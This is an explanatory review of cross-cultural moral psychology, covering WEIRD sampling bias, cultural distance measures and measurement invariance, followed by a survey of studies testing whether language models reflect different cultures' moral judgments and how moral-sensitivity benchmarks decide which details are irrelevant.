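The term WEIRD comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), a critique of psychologists' samples. It cites the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who found that 68% of samples in six leading journals from 2003 to 2007 came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries. Those countries had only 12% of the world's population. In the main social psychology journal, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. Henrich and colleagues calculate that an American undergraduate was over 4,000 times more likely to take part in a study than a random person from outside the West.

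Such narrow samples would matter less if people everywhere gave similar answers, or if WEIRD people were near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared populations and concluded that WEIRD people are often at one end of the range. They still expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology, but they argue that researchers can't tell which findings are universal when nearly all participants come from one kind of society.

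Some psychologists think the problem is less serious. Inzlicht, in *Keep cognitive psychology WEIRD*, argues that researchers have overstated cultural differences in basic perception, but he accepts that culture clearly matters for moral reasoning. Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, defends convenience samples for basic research. A group of Californian students may well be enough to show that a mental process exists, but not whether people in Lagos think a victim's age should count.

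Samples have since widened, but slowly. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, repeated the count in the same journals for 2014 to 2018. The American share had fallen to 62%, mostly because of more European samples. Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East together supplied only about 5%. In the social psychology journal, the share of American samples made up of students fell to 39%, but another 43% now came from Mechanical Turk. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) put the American share in six leading journals at 59% for 2024. Petrutiu (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, found that Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together made up 8.7% of samples in five British journals.

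A shortage of non-Western samples mostly makes real variation harder to find, and even a large international study can miss it. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* argues that the design of a large replication project may explain why it found little evidence of cultural differences.

Sampling exaggerates variation when researchers recruit different kinds of people in different places. A difference between students in Chicago and farmers in rural India may come from schooling, income or age. If Haidt, Koller and Dias had asked only students in Philadelphia and poorer adults in Recife about harmless offences, they would have mistaken a large class difference for a cultural one. The Moral Machine has the same problem because its players chose to take part.

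### Why "non-WEIRD" is not one culture

The five parts of the WEIRD label don't always go together. Japan, for example, is educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, but not Western. Ghai argues in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy* that people don't divide neatly into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. The entry *WEIRD* in FORRT's research glossary mentions the related criticism that the label erases variation between and within societies.

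The label also encourages researchers to treat a few well-studied places as typical of everywhere outside the West. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons* analysed nearly 1.5 million scientific abstracts and 60 large cross-cultural projects. Confucian East Asia dominated the research on non-WEIRD societies, and psychologists tended to generalise from it to non-WEIRD cultures as a whole. Central Asia, the Caribbean, Middle Africa and the Pacific Islands were almost absent.

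In research on intention in Fiji, Yasawans and Indo-Fijians differed from North Americans in opposite directions. A researcher who studied only one of these groups could have wrongly concluded that non-WEIRD people in general care less about intention, or that they care more, depending on the group.

### Measuring cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, replace the two categories with a number for how far apart any two populations are. They used the World Values Survey answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries, and adapted a formula that biologists use to measure genetic differences between populations:

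F = (H_T − H_G) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from both populations combined answer a question differently. H_G is the chance that two people from the same population do. F is 0 if people disagree with their compatriots as often as with people from the two countries combined, and 1 if everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no. The cultural distance between two countries is the average of F over many questions.

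Suppose two thirds of people in one country think it should matter that the man who broke Maria's drill is her brother, and a third think so in another country of the same size. Two people picked at random from the same country disagree 4/9 of the time (2 × 2/3 × 1/3), so H_G is 4/9. In the combined population half think so, so H_T is 1/2. F is (1/2 − 4/9) / (1/2), or about 0.11.

The table gives some of the distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues found. The distances within a country or the European Union are averages over pairs of regions.

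| Comparison | Cultural distance |
|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 |
| United States and Great Britain | 0.046 |
| United States and India | 0.093 |
| United States and Japan | 0.115 |
| United States and Norway | 0.124 |
| United States and China | 0.150 |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 |
| Within the United States | 0.01 |
| Within China | 0.05 |
| Within the European Union | 0.09 |
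| Within India | 0.11 |

Norway, which meets all five WEIRD criteria, is further from the United States than India is. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) but much further from each other than either is from the United States. Two countries' distances from the United States therefore don't show whether they resemble each other.

Cultural distance is only a rough guide to disagreement about moral features, because the survey also covers many other things, such as how often people attend religious services and how important they consider family. Two countries could be far apart because of religion and politics but agree completely about whether Maria's brother should pay for the drill.

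### What a country average says about one citizen

F is also the share of the total variation in answers that is between the two populations. In the drill example, about 11% of the variation is between the countries and 89% is among people within them. Every distance from the United States or China that Muthukrishna and colleagues report is below 0.3, so in each of these comparisons more than 70% of the variation is among people within the same country.

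The drill example can also show how little an average reveals about one person. If there are three people from each country, two from the first might think kinship should matter, but only one from the second. In four of the nine possible pairs of one person from each country, the person from the first country thinks kinship should matter and the other doesn't, as the averages suggest. In another four, the two people agree. In the last, only the person from the second country thinks kinship should matter. Guessing each person's view from the majority view in their country would be wrong a third of the time.

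Real differences between countries can be small. In Cappelen and colleagues' survey about dividing money, a person's country explained only 8.4% of the variation. Regions within a country can also differ more than countries do. The average distance between two regions of India (0.11) is greater than the distance between India as a whole and the United States (0.093).

An average can also hide how divided a country is. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Brazil and Turkey score almost the same on a standard measure of individualism (38 and 37), but Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values overall. F reflects such differences because it compares the full spread of answers.

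Country can still matter a good deal when many answers are taken together. *Machine Learning Culture* measures cultural distance by how accurately a computer can tell people's country from their survey answers. Answers to fifty questions can form a recognisable pattern even when the country difference on each question is a poor guide to any individual.

### Does the question mean the same thing in both places?

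A question's meaning can change in translation. In English, "wrong" describes both a mistaken act and an immoral one. Suppose a researcher asks whether it was wrong of a man to take someone else's bag, thinking it was his own, and the translator picks a word that means "mistaken". Respondents will say yes, and the researcher may conclude that they ignore intention. Researchers often check a translation by having someone else translate it back, but the second translator could translate that word back as "wrong", and nobody would notice the problem.

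Some groups also choose the ends of a rating scale more often than others. Muthukrishna and colleagues dealt with this by merging answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", so that only opposite views counted as different. They acknowledge that this also removes real differences in strength, because they couldn't tell whether people in one country held a view more strongly or just answered more extremely.

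Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. They often test this with a simple model of how people answer:

answer = a + b × concern + error

Here "concern" is how much someone really cares about, say, loyalty. The number a is the answer that someone with no concern would give, and b is how much the answer rises with each extra unit of concern. Suppose people in two countries have 2 units of concern each, and b is 1 in both countries. If a is 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, the average answers will be 3 and 4, and people in the second country will seem to care more about loyalty even though they don't.

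There are three main levels of invariance:

- **Configural:** the same questions go together in each group, so that people who score high on one loyalty question tend to score high on the others.
- **Metric:** b is also the same in each group, so researchers can compare how concern for loyalty relates to other things.
- **Scalar:** a is the same as well, and only then can researchers safely compare the groups' averages.

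The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire failed this kind of test. It was meant to measure five concerns, but researchers found that this five-part structure lacked invariance, especially outside the West, for example in Iran. A gap between two countries' average purity scores could therefore come from the questions rather than from how much people care about purity. According to *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), Atari and colleagues revised the questionnaire in response to calls for a better measure.

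A failed test doesn't show that two societies have the same moral concerns. If answers to questions about loyalty and authority are correlated in one country but not in another, people in the two countries may think of those concerns differently, which would itself be a cultural difference.

A similar puzzle has arisen with a questionnaire about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever brings about the most good overall. One part of the questionnaire measures impartial concern for other people's welfare. According to *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a study of the French version, people in Turkey who scored higher on impartial concern also scored higher on psychopathy, unlike people in France and the United States. It would be odd for callous people to care more about strangers, so perhaps some Turkish participants understood the impartial concern questions differently. But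 the problem could equally lie in the psychopathy questions.

### What paired cases can and cannot fix

Researchers avoid part of this problem by comparing a group's ratings of two versions of a case. Subtracting one rating from the other removes a, so it doesn't matter if one group rates everything more harshly. But b still affects how large the difference looks.

In the earlier example of two villages, intention seemed to have different weight because one village rated the accident 2 and the other rated it 4. If people in the second village are reluctant to use the low end of the scale, intention may have the same weight in both.

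Claims about how much weight people give a feature are therefore more vulnerable than claims about whether they treat it as relevant, and most of the variation between societies seems to be in weight. Using only a narrow part of the scale can shrink the measured effect of intention but can't reverse it, so it can't explain why Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts while North Americans and Indo-Fijians did the opposite. It could still make a real effect too small to detect in a sample of 30 people. And if people misunderstand the scale completely, as Dan Sperber suspected some Yasawans had, even a feature they care about a great deal may seem to have no effect.

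Forced choices avoid the rating scale altogether, so response style is an unlikely explanation for the Moral Machine's country differences.

### The same principle with different facts

Even when a question works equally well in two societies, people may answer it differently because they have different beliefs about what the act is or what it will do. The psychologist Karl Duncker made this argument in *Ethical Relativity?* (1939), and the psychologist Solomon Asch took it up in *Social Psychology* (1952). They held that people judge an act by what it means to them in its situation, so two societies may share a principle but reach opposite verdicts on what looks to an outsider like the same act.

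One of Duncker's examples is lending money at interest. In a society where most borrowers are poor people trying to get through a bad year, a lender who charges interest is profiting from a neighbour's misfortune. In a society where most borrowers are investing in a business, the lender is taking a share of the profit. People in both societies could agree that exploiting someone's need is wrong, but only those in the first would condemn interest.

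Asch discusses societies in which children killed their ageing parents. If people there believe that the dead remain forever in the state of health in which they died, a son who kills his father before the father becomes frail is sparing him an eternity of weakness. Someone from another society might agree that children should look after their parents, and might even do the same if they shared the belief.

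This argument fits well with the belief in Bhubaneswar that a widow who eats fish will end up wronging her dead husband, and with the Yasawans' doubts about whether the accidents were really accidental.

Whether people in such cases differ about relevance depends on how a researcher describes the feature. People in Bhubaneswar consider it morally relevant whether a widow eats fish, and people in California don't. But people in both places may consider it relevant whether she wrongs her husband. A study that varies only what she eats will find a difference, while one that varies whether she wrongs him may not.

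### When people agree on the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that different factual beliefs couldn't explain. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), based on fieldwork with the Hopi of Arizona, he describes children playing so roughly with captured birds that the birds often died. Hopi adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt asked whether they thought birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death, but he found no such belief. He concluded that the Hopi and Americans like him probably disagreed about how much an animal's suffering matters.

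Brandt couldn't rule out a relevant belief that he hadn't thought to ask about. But Duncker's argument can't be tested if an act's "meaning" includes how bad the act seems to people, because any two groups that disagree about the act would then, by definition, see different meanings in it. The argument is testable only if the meaning consists of beliefs that researchers can identify without knowing whether people condemn the act, such as beliefs about whether a bird feels pain.

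When Haidt and colleagues excluded answers in which people saw harm in the supposedly harmless offences, the difference between social classes remained. This is good evidence that people can disagree about moral relevance even when they agree that nobody was hurt, although the disagreement was mainly between classes.

Cappelen and colleagues' survey also held some facts fixed. Respondents knew that both recipients had the same standard of living, yet the share they gave the stranger still varied between countries. It's hard to see how different beliefs about the recipients' needs could account for this variation. But the survey didn't fix every relevant belief, since some respondents may have expected a friend to return the favour and a stranger not to.

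The beliefs people reported to Haidt and colleagues may be a result of their moral judgments and not the cause, because someone who already disapproves of an act may look for a harm to justify that judgment. A better test is to state the facts in the story and see whether the judgment changes, provided people accept those facts.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Nobody can yet say what share of the reported variation is about moral relevance, because few studies rule out all three alternatives. Suppose a study finds that people in one country go easier on Maria's brother than on a stranger who broke her drill, while people in another country treat the two alike. A researcher could check the result as follows:

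1. **Compare similar people.** Recruit people of similar age, schooling and income in both countries, or weight each sample to match its country's population. If the difference disappears, it probably came from who took part. Report how many people gave each answer as well as the average, in case opposite views cancel out.
2. **Check the wording.** Ask some participants to explain the question in their own words. If they describe a different question, fix the translation before comparing anything.
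3. **Add a case with an obvious answer.** For example, compare a man who returns the drill with one who steals it. If people in the second country rate both the same, the question isn't working there. If their ratings differ less than the first country's on every pair of cases, they may be using less of the scale. If only the brother and the stranger get similar ratings, response style is a poor explanation.
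4. **Fix the facts.** Ask what people think happened, since they may assume that a brother is more likely to have broken the drill by accident. Then say in both versions that the man dropped it through carelessness and could afford a new one, and ask for the verdicts again. If the difference disappears, the two countries probably disagreed about the facts.
5. **Ask whether the feature should count.** If the difference is still there, show people both versions together and ask whether being her brother should matter, and why. If people in the first country say yes and people in the second say no, they differ in endorsed relevance. If both say no, kinship has only revealed relevance in the first country, and people there may regard their own verdicts as a mistake.

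## Do language models follow one culture's view of what is relevant?

Finding out whether two societies disagree about whether a feature is morally relevant requires interviewing many people in both. A researcher who can't afford to recruit people in Nigeria or Morocco might have a language model answer in their place. This only works if the model can reproduce Nigerians' or Moroccans' judgments about what matters, and not just those of the people who wrote most of its training text.

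Some researchers have asked models for their own verdicts in different languages, while others have asked them to predict how people in a particular country would answer. A model could be good at one task and bad at the other, just as someone from Ohio might judge an act by Ohio standards and still know what people in Lagos would say about it.

### Early studies with the Moral Machine

In 2024, several teams gave models the Moral Machine's dilemmas. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) translated 460 of these dilemmas into 107 languages and tested 19 models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. For six features, they recorded how often each model saved the side people tend to favour. They then measured the distance between the model's six rates in each language and those of human players in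 countries where people speak that language. A distance of 0 means perfect agreement, and the maximum is about 2.45.

Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, had an average distance from people below 0.6, which is equivalent to a difference of about 25 percentage points on every feature. GPT-4o Mini did badly because its answers were close to all or nothing. For example, it always saved humans over pets. Most models were about as far from people in widely spoken languages as in less common ones, and Llama 3.1 70B was further from people in English (0.58) than in Chinese (0.38). This is evidence against the idea that models simply follow English speakers.

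*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared 52 models with the average human player, apparently using only English prompts. Many models gave features more weight than people do. GPT-4's average marginal component effect (AMCE) for saving the larger group was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. Other models reversed a human preference. For example, Claude 3 Opus tended to save people of lower status.

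*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) tested models in the ten languages of the Moral Machine website. Seven models gave enough usable answers to analyse, and none grouped the languages the way human players' choices group countries. The models' preferences were not always stronger than people's. The average size of the nine AMCEs was 0.27 for people, 0.26 for Llama 3 70B and 0.15 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Three smaller models seemed to choose at random.

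Llama 3 70B's choices were among the closest to people's in Jin and colleagues' study, but the furthest from people's in Vida and colleagues' study. In the latter, it tended to save the smaller group, and pets over humans. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues asked whom the car "should save", while Vida and colleagues told the model to pick one of two numbered scenarios. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to even smaller changes, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

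These studies varied the features of a case, so in principle they can show which features affect the answers and by how much. But if a new label can also change the answers, a difference between two languages may have nothing to do with culture.

### Predicting what people in other countries think

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, compared language models' outputs with answers to two international surveys about practices such as divorce and cheating on taxes. They gave each model pairs of opposing sentences, for example that abortion is always justifiable in a certain country and that it is never justifiable there, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

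The topics that divided countries most in the surveys were not reliably the ones on which a model's scores varied most between countries. The scores also varied much less than people's answers did, with a variance across countries of at most 0.021 for any model, compared with 0.075 in the World Values Survey. This second comparison is less reliable, because a model's score is a difference between two probabilities, which isn't measured in the same units as a survey answer.

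The models were also tiny by current standards. All of them, including versions of GPT-2, BLOOM and Qwen, had fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The study measured only overall approval, which could be the same for divorce in two countries that disagree about whether cruelty or childlessness is a good reason for it.

A larger study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail et al., *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), tested whether more capable models could predict people's answers to the revised moral foundations questionnaire. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers collected answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond, repeating every question ten times, and ran similar tests on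 Llama and Gemini Pro.

The models overestimated how strongly people hold moral concerns in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernised ones. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa.

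The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, then prompted the models in the languages used in the survey, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concerns. The same pattern appeared with a questionnaire based on the theory of morality as cooperation, which covered 63 countries.

The human answers came from online surveys, so they may not represent each country well. Differences in how people use rating scales could also make a model seem to underestimate moral concern in some countries, but these differences would explain a general shortfall better than one concentrated in equality and purity.

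The researchers didn't vary any feature of a case, so these results are only about the weight of broad moral concerns. A model could underestimate how much Moroccans care about purity but still correctly predict that they would excuse an accident. The models were also wrong about Western countries, in the opposite direction, so the results don't show that models follow the Western view.

### Does the language of the question or of the reasoning matter?

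Many models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If a model's verdict changes when the whole conversation switches from English to Chinese, the cause could be the language of the story or the language of the reasoning. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the two separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*.

The researchers used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese collection. Each model judged whether the narrator was in the wrong. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

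Suppose a model gives the following shares of "in the wrong" verdicts (the numbers are invented):

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 50% | 42% |
| Story in Chinese | 47% | 40% |

Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers the share by 8 points for the English story and 7 for the Chinese one, an average of 7.5. Switching the story to Chinese lowers it by 3 points when the reasoning is in English and 2 when the reasoning is in Chinese, an average of 2.5.

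Nine models completed all four combinations: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Ernie 4.5, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano and GPT-OSS-20B. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language shifted the share by 7.2 points on average, compared with 3.5 for the story language. The results for the Chinese stories were almost the same. When the story and reasoning were in the same language, models were usually more lenient in Chinese.

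Li and colleagues then estimated how much concerns such as care and loyalty affected the verdicts. The order of importance stayed nearly the same in every combination (an average rank correlation of 0.88). They conclude that the models applied the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. They also write that the language of reasoning activates "genuinely different moral frameworks", but the stable order is evidence against this.

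However, greater leniency can't be the whole explanation. With Claude Sonnet 4, changing either language shifted the overall share by less than 3 points on average but changed up to 19% of individual verdicts, so some must have become harsher while others became more lenient. The language may have affected which details of a story counted, or those verdicts may have been close calls that any change of wording could have reversed. The researchers took only one answer per version, so they couldn't measure how often a verdict changes when the language stays the same.

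The instructions also changed more than the language. One example gave the model an identity by telling it that it was a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the changes but did not remove them. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to come with more lenient verdicts, so the models may have been lenient in Chinese because they considered the case less thoroughly.

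Most models moved further from Chinese people's judgments when working in Chinese, which suggests that the shift did not reflect Chinese morality. On the Chinese stories, the original human respondents judged the narrator to be in the wrong half the time. The models did so only about 30% of the time, and most became even more lenient in Chinese. The human figure comes from a multiple-choice test that the researchers converted into yes-or-no verdicts, so it is only a rough guide to what Chinese people think.

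### Do models pick up a country's experience of corruption?

People who live under corrupt governments may be more tolerant of tax evasion. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested whether models absorb such attitudes from the languages those people speak. Six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3) rated how acceptable various acts were on a five-point scale in nine languages. The languages ranged from Danish, whose speakers have some of the least corrupt institutions in the world, to Bengali.

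In the first study, the stories described the institutional problem openly. Ratings varied no more between languages than they did for ordinary personal dilemmas, such as lying to a friend. The language of the prompt accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in ratings.

The second study added stories that left it unclear whether institutions were working. The languages differed more on these stories than on the personal dilemmas. But Powdthavee's main test, chosen in advance, compared the unclear stories with the explicit ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.086). Pairs of languages with more different institutions also didn't reliably produce more different ratings (the correlation was 0.16, not significant). Leaving out Chinese raised the correlation to 0.52, but Powdthavee made that choice after seeing the data and says the result needs replication.

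Powdthavee suggests that models learn attitudes from each language, but that their training to be safe and helpful overrides these attitudes when a prompt openly mentions corruption. Duncker's argument about factual beliefs suggests that a model might instead assume officials are honest when a story is in Danish and dishonest when it is in Hindi, while applying the same principle to both. Stating the facts in the prompt would then remove the difference even without safety training.

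The study mostly compares overall approval, and it includes no human ratings of the same stories. The closest thing to evidence of a difference in what models treat as relevant comes from Thai, where models were fairly permissive when the story left the institutional failure unclear but much stricter when the story stated it. This pattern appeared in no other language, and because it was picked out from nine languages after the results were known, it could easily be chance.

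The models' ratings hardly varied between languages when a story set family ties against merit. Cappelen and colleagues found that how much people favour those close to them varies between countries, so the ratings may fail to reflect a real difference. But their study was about dividing a windfall, not giving a cousin a job, and people in different countries might agree more about the job.

Prompting a model in a language is a poor substitute for asking its speakers, as results in Mandarin show. Powdthavee cites work by Haslett and colleagues in which models answered moral questions in Mandarin more like Western people than like Chinese people. Even models made in China did this, and telling a model to answer as a Chinese person made little difference. DeepSeek was also stricter than Western models about the institutional stories in Mandarin, with an average rating of 2.36 compared with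 2.84 in the first study. Powdthavee thinks the cause may be political moderation, in which case the ratings would reflect a company's rules rather than the morals of Mandarin speakers.

### Cultural fit or instability?

If a model's verdict changes with the language of the prompt, the model may have adapted to the people who speak that language, or its verdict may never have been stable. To tell which, a tester has to know how much the verdict varies when the language stays the same, and what speakers of each language think.

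Suppose a tester asks a model many times whether a man who broke Maria's drill must pay for it. In English, the model excuses her brother 60% of the time and a stranger 20% of the time, so kinship has an effect of 40 percentage points. In Hindi, it excuses her brother 80% of the time and a stranger 20% of the time, so the effect is 60 points.

The tester should first repeat the test in English with the question reworded, the options in a different order and the labels changed. If the effect of kinship then ranges from 30 to 65 points, wording alone could account for the 20-point gap between English and Hindi. The tester should also use more than one Hindi translation. Jin and colleagues did part of this check by giving two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed for 76% of the dilemmas. The models had only two options, so their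 answers to the other 24% must have split three to two.

If the gap between languages is larger than this, the next step is to give the same paired case to English speakers and Hindi speakers. An effect of about 40 points among the English speakers and 60 among the Hindi speakers would be good evidence of cultural fit. If the effect among the Hindi speakers were instead 20 points, the model would have moved in the wrong direction, even if its answers were stable.

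The tester also needs to separate the effect of language from the effect of place. Many Nigerians would ask a model the question in English, and Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain may disagree with each other. Naming the country in an English prompt would show whether the model's verdict depends on the user's location or only on the language.

A tester could also show people the model's answers. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers from different language regions chose which of two morals they preferred for a story. The morals came from people with the reader's own background, people from elsewhere, or models. Readers' choices among the human morals depended somewhat on culture, but more on whether the moral suited the story. A tester could similarly ask Hindi speakers whether they prefer the reasons a model gives in Hindi or a translation of the reasons it gives in English.

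None of these studies carried out the whole test. Vida and colleagues came closest by comparing features across languages in both models and people, and they found no cultural fit. But the models they tested are old, and the results seem to depend heavily on the prompt.

### Can simulated respondents replace people on a panel?

Simulated respondents can't yet replace people on a validation panel. Zewail and colleagues found the largest errors for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa, regions that psychologists rarely study and where a tester would be most tempted to use simulated respondents. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail says that social scientists should not replace human participants with models.

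Telling a model to answer as a particular person doesn't solve this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, notes that such instructions shift models' moral judgments. But telling a model to answer as a Moroccan can change its answers without making them more like a Moroccan's.

A panel also has to reflect how divided people are. Closeness to a victim, for example, divided the Irvine students. A model that gave the majority's answer every time, as GPT-4o Mini nearly did in some dilemmas, would make that feature look uncontroversial.

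Most importantly, none of these studies asked models to predict which features people in a country would say should count, which is what a tester asks a panel. A model that predicts questionnaire scores well might still predict these answers badly. If a tester uses one model to simulate the panel and then tests a similar model, both may make the same error about what people in Morocco consider relevant, and the test would not detect it.

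Newer models may do better, but this isn't certain. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study, larger open models tended to give answers closer to people's, but GPT-4o's answers were further from people's than GPT-4's were. These studies tested no models released in 2026, and the main evidence on predicting people's answers comes from older models such as GPT-4o.

A tester could still use a model to help decide what to ask. For example, the tester could take a model's suggestion that people in Morocco might care whether the borrower was a guest in Maria's house, and ask Moroccans about it. If the suggestion is wrong, the tester has wasted only one question.

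## Can a panel from one culture mistake a defensible difference for inconsistency?

A panel can make this mistake because if it considers a feature irrelevant, any verdict that changes with that feature counts as a fault, even if people in another society would change their verdict in the same way and could explain why. How often this happens depends on which features testers vary and who judges whether those features are relevant. So far, testers have mostly relied on a handful of people for that judgment, sometimes only themselves.

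### How testers decide that a detail is irrelevant

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* introduces MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral stories that GPT-5.4 wrote around concerns such as care, loyalty and sanctity. To add noise, the researchers put an unrelated anecdote before a story, placed the story after an old chat about something else, or had GPT-5.4 work extra details into the story itself. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each story with and without the noise, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were.

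Details inside the story carry the most risk because they become facts of the case. GPT-5.4 first added details with no moral content, then others that "might be morally relevant under other circumstances" but were supposed to be irrelevant in that story. Two experts checked a sample and, after 30 stories, were in "almost total agreement" that the additions had no bearing on the dilemmas.

In one of the stories, the Patel family meets every New Year to share out the care of its ageing members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, but her father says that the tradition teaches younger relatives their duties. The altered version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and the fact that Anika works as a nurse. Hardly anyone would care about the clock. But some families would think that her training gives her a greater duty to look after her grandparents, while others would think that she has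 earned a rest after nursing strangers all week.

The models did well on this test. On a scale where 1 means identical, lists for the same story had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated stories scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The noise changed how many features the models listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise type, but the researchers conclude that the moral content stayed much the same.

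MORPH-1K would hardly penalise a model for treating Anika's job as relevant. If a model lists ten features for the altered story, and nine match the original list with a similarity of 0.86 while the tenth, about her job, scores 0.60, the average falls only to 0.83. For the same reason, the measure could fail to detect that a model had been distracted by a truly irrelevant detail. A test that used the same details but compared verdicts would be much stricter. The researchers acknowledge that all the stories are in English and that their list of moral concerns is Western.

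The anecdotes came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, in which Zhang and colleagues assembled 30 short texts and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One text describes a picnic under a linden tree, and another a drunk with bad breath at a railway station. The researchers removed by hand any text with a moral lesson and any about an extreme event, such as a death in the family, because such an event could excuse someone from their usual duties.

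They then placed the texts before dilemmas from three existing collections and tested four models. The texts had the largest effect on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. In dilemmas with a clearly preferable answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts lowered its chance of choosing that answer by more than 30 percentage points on average. Most of that drop seems to come from adding any text at all, because models did at most slightly over 10 points worse with unpleasant texts than with neutral ones. GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, showed no significant change when judging other people's behaviour. The largest effect of the pictures was under two points.

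Even here, irrelevance depended partly on the question. One model's written reasoning suggested that an anecdote about an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and so affected what they were likely to do. That is a fair point when predicting someone's actions, but a poor one when judging what they should do. Zhang and colleagues accept that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual", and say they can't guarantee that their texts are irrelevant for every purpose.

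Other tests rely on similar checks. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, two reviewers read 100 altered stories and agreed that all of them kept the original moral conflict. MORPH-1K takes its method for adding details from *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), for which one moral philosopher chose 12 stories from a shortlist of 30. The stories deliberately mixed relevant and irrelevant facts, and several models were worse than people at picking out the relevant ones.

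### What a check of thirty stories can show

Suppose the two experts had agreed completely, and the 30 stories were a random sample of the 1,000. Some of the other stories could still contain a detail that the experts would have called relevant. If a proportion p of all the stories did, the chance of finding none in a sample of 30 would be (1 − p)³⁰. That chance is 5%, the usual threshold, when p is 9.5%, so finding none in the sample is compatible with about 95 such stories in the full set. Finding one would raise the upper limit on p to about 15%. Finding none in a sample of 100 would lower it to 3%.

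A larger sample reduces only this kind of error. Even if the two experts read all 1,000 stories, the tester would learn only what they, and people who judge as they do, consider irrelevant. If a fifth of the world's population thought Anika's job mattered, two people picked at random would both call it irrelevant 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Two people picked at random from a society where only one person in fifty thought so would both call it irrelevant 96% of the time, and their agreement would look like strong evidence that the job doesn't matter.

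GPT-5.4 wrote the morally irrelevant details and was also one of the eight models tested, which creates a further problem. The MORPH-1K researchers reject using one language model to grade another's moral sensitivity, because the grader would need the ability that the test is meant to measure. But writing morally irrelevant details also requires that ability. The experts' check is the main safeguard, since the software that screened GPT-5.4's first additions only scored the story's moral vocabulary.

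A model might also be worst at predicting which details people care about on the topics where cultures differ most. The tiny models that Mohammadi and colleagues tested underestimated disagreement between countries, especially on sexuality and family. GPT-5.4 may well do better, but a model that underestimates disagreement about family duties could easily add a family detail as if it mattered to nobody.

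### Picnics and family ties

A panel from one culture can safely judge most of the details in these tests. For example, no society is known to hold that a pleasant picnic changes whether someone should help the victim of a hit-and-run, so a model that changes its answer after reading about the picnic has made a mistake by anyone's standards. A panel of two is probably enough for details like that.

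Whole societies give moral weight to kinship, rank, age and honest mistakes in some cases. For example, most of Miller and Bersoff's Indian participants put a duty to a friend or relative ahead of justice. People in Los Angeles excuse a blow struck by honest mistake, but people on Yasawa apparently do not.

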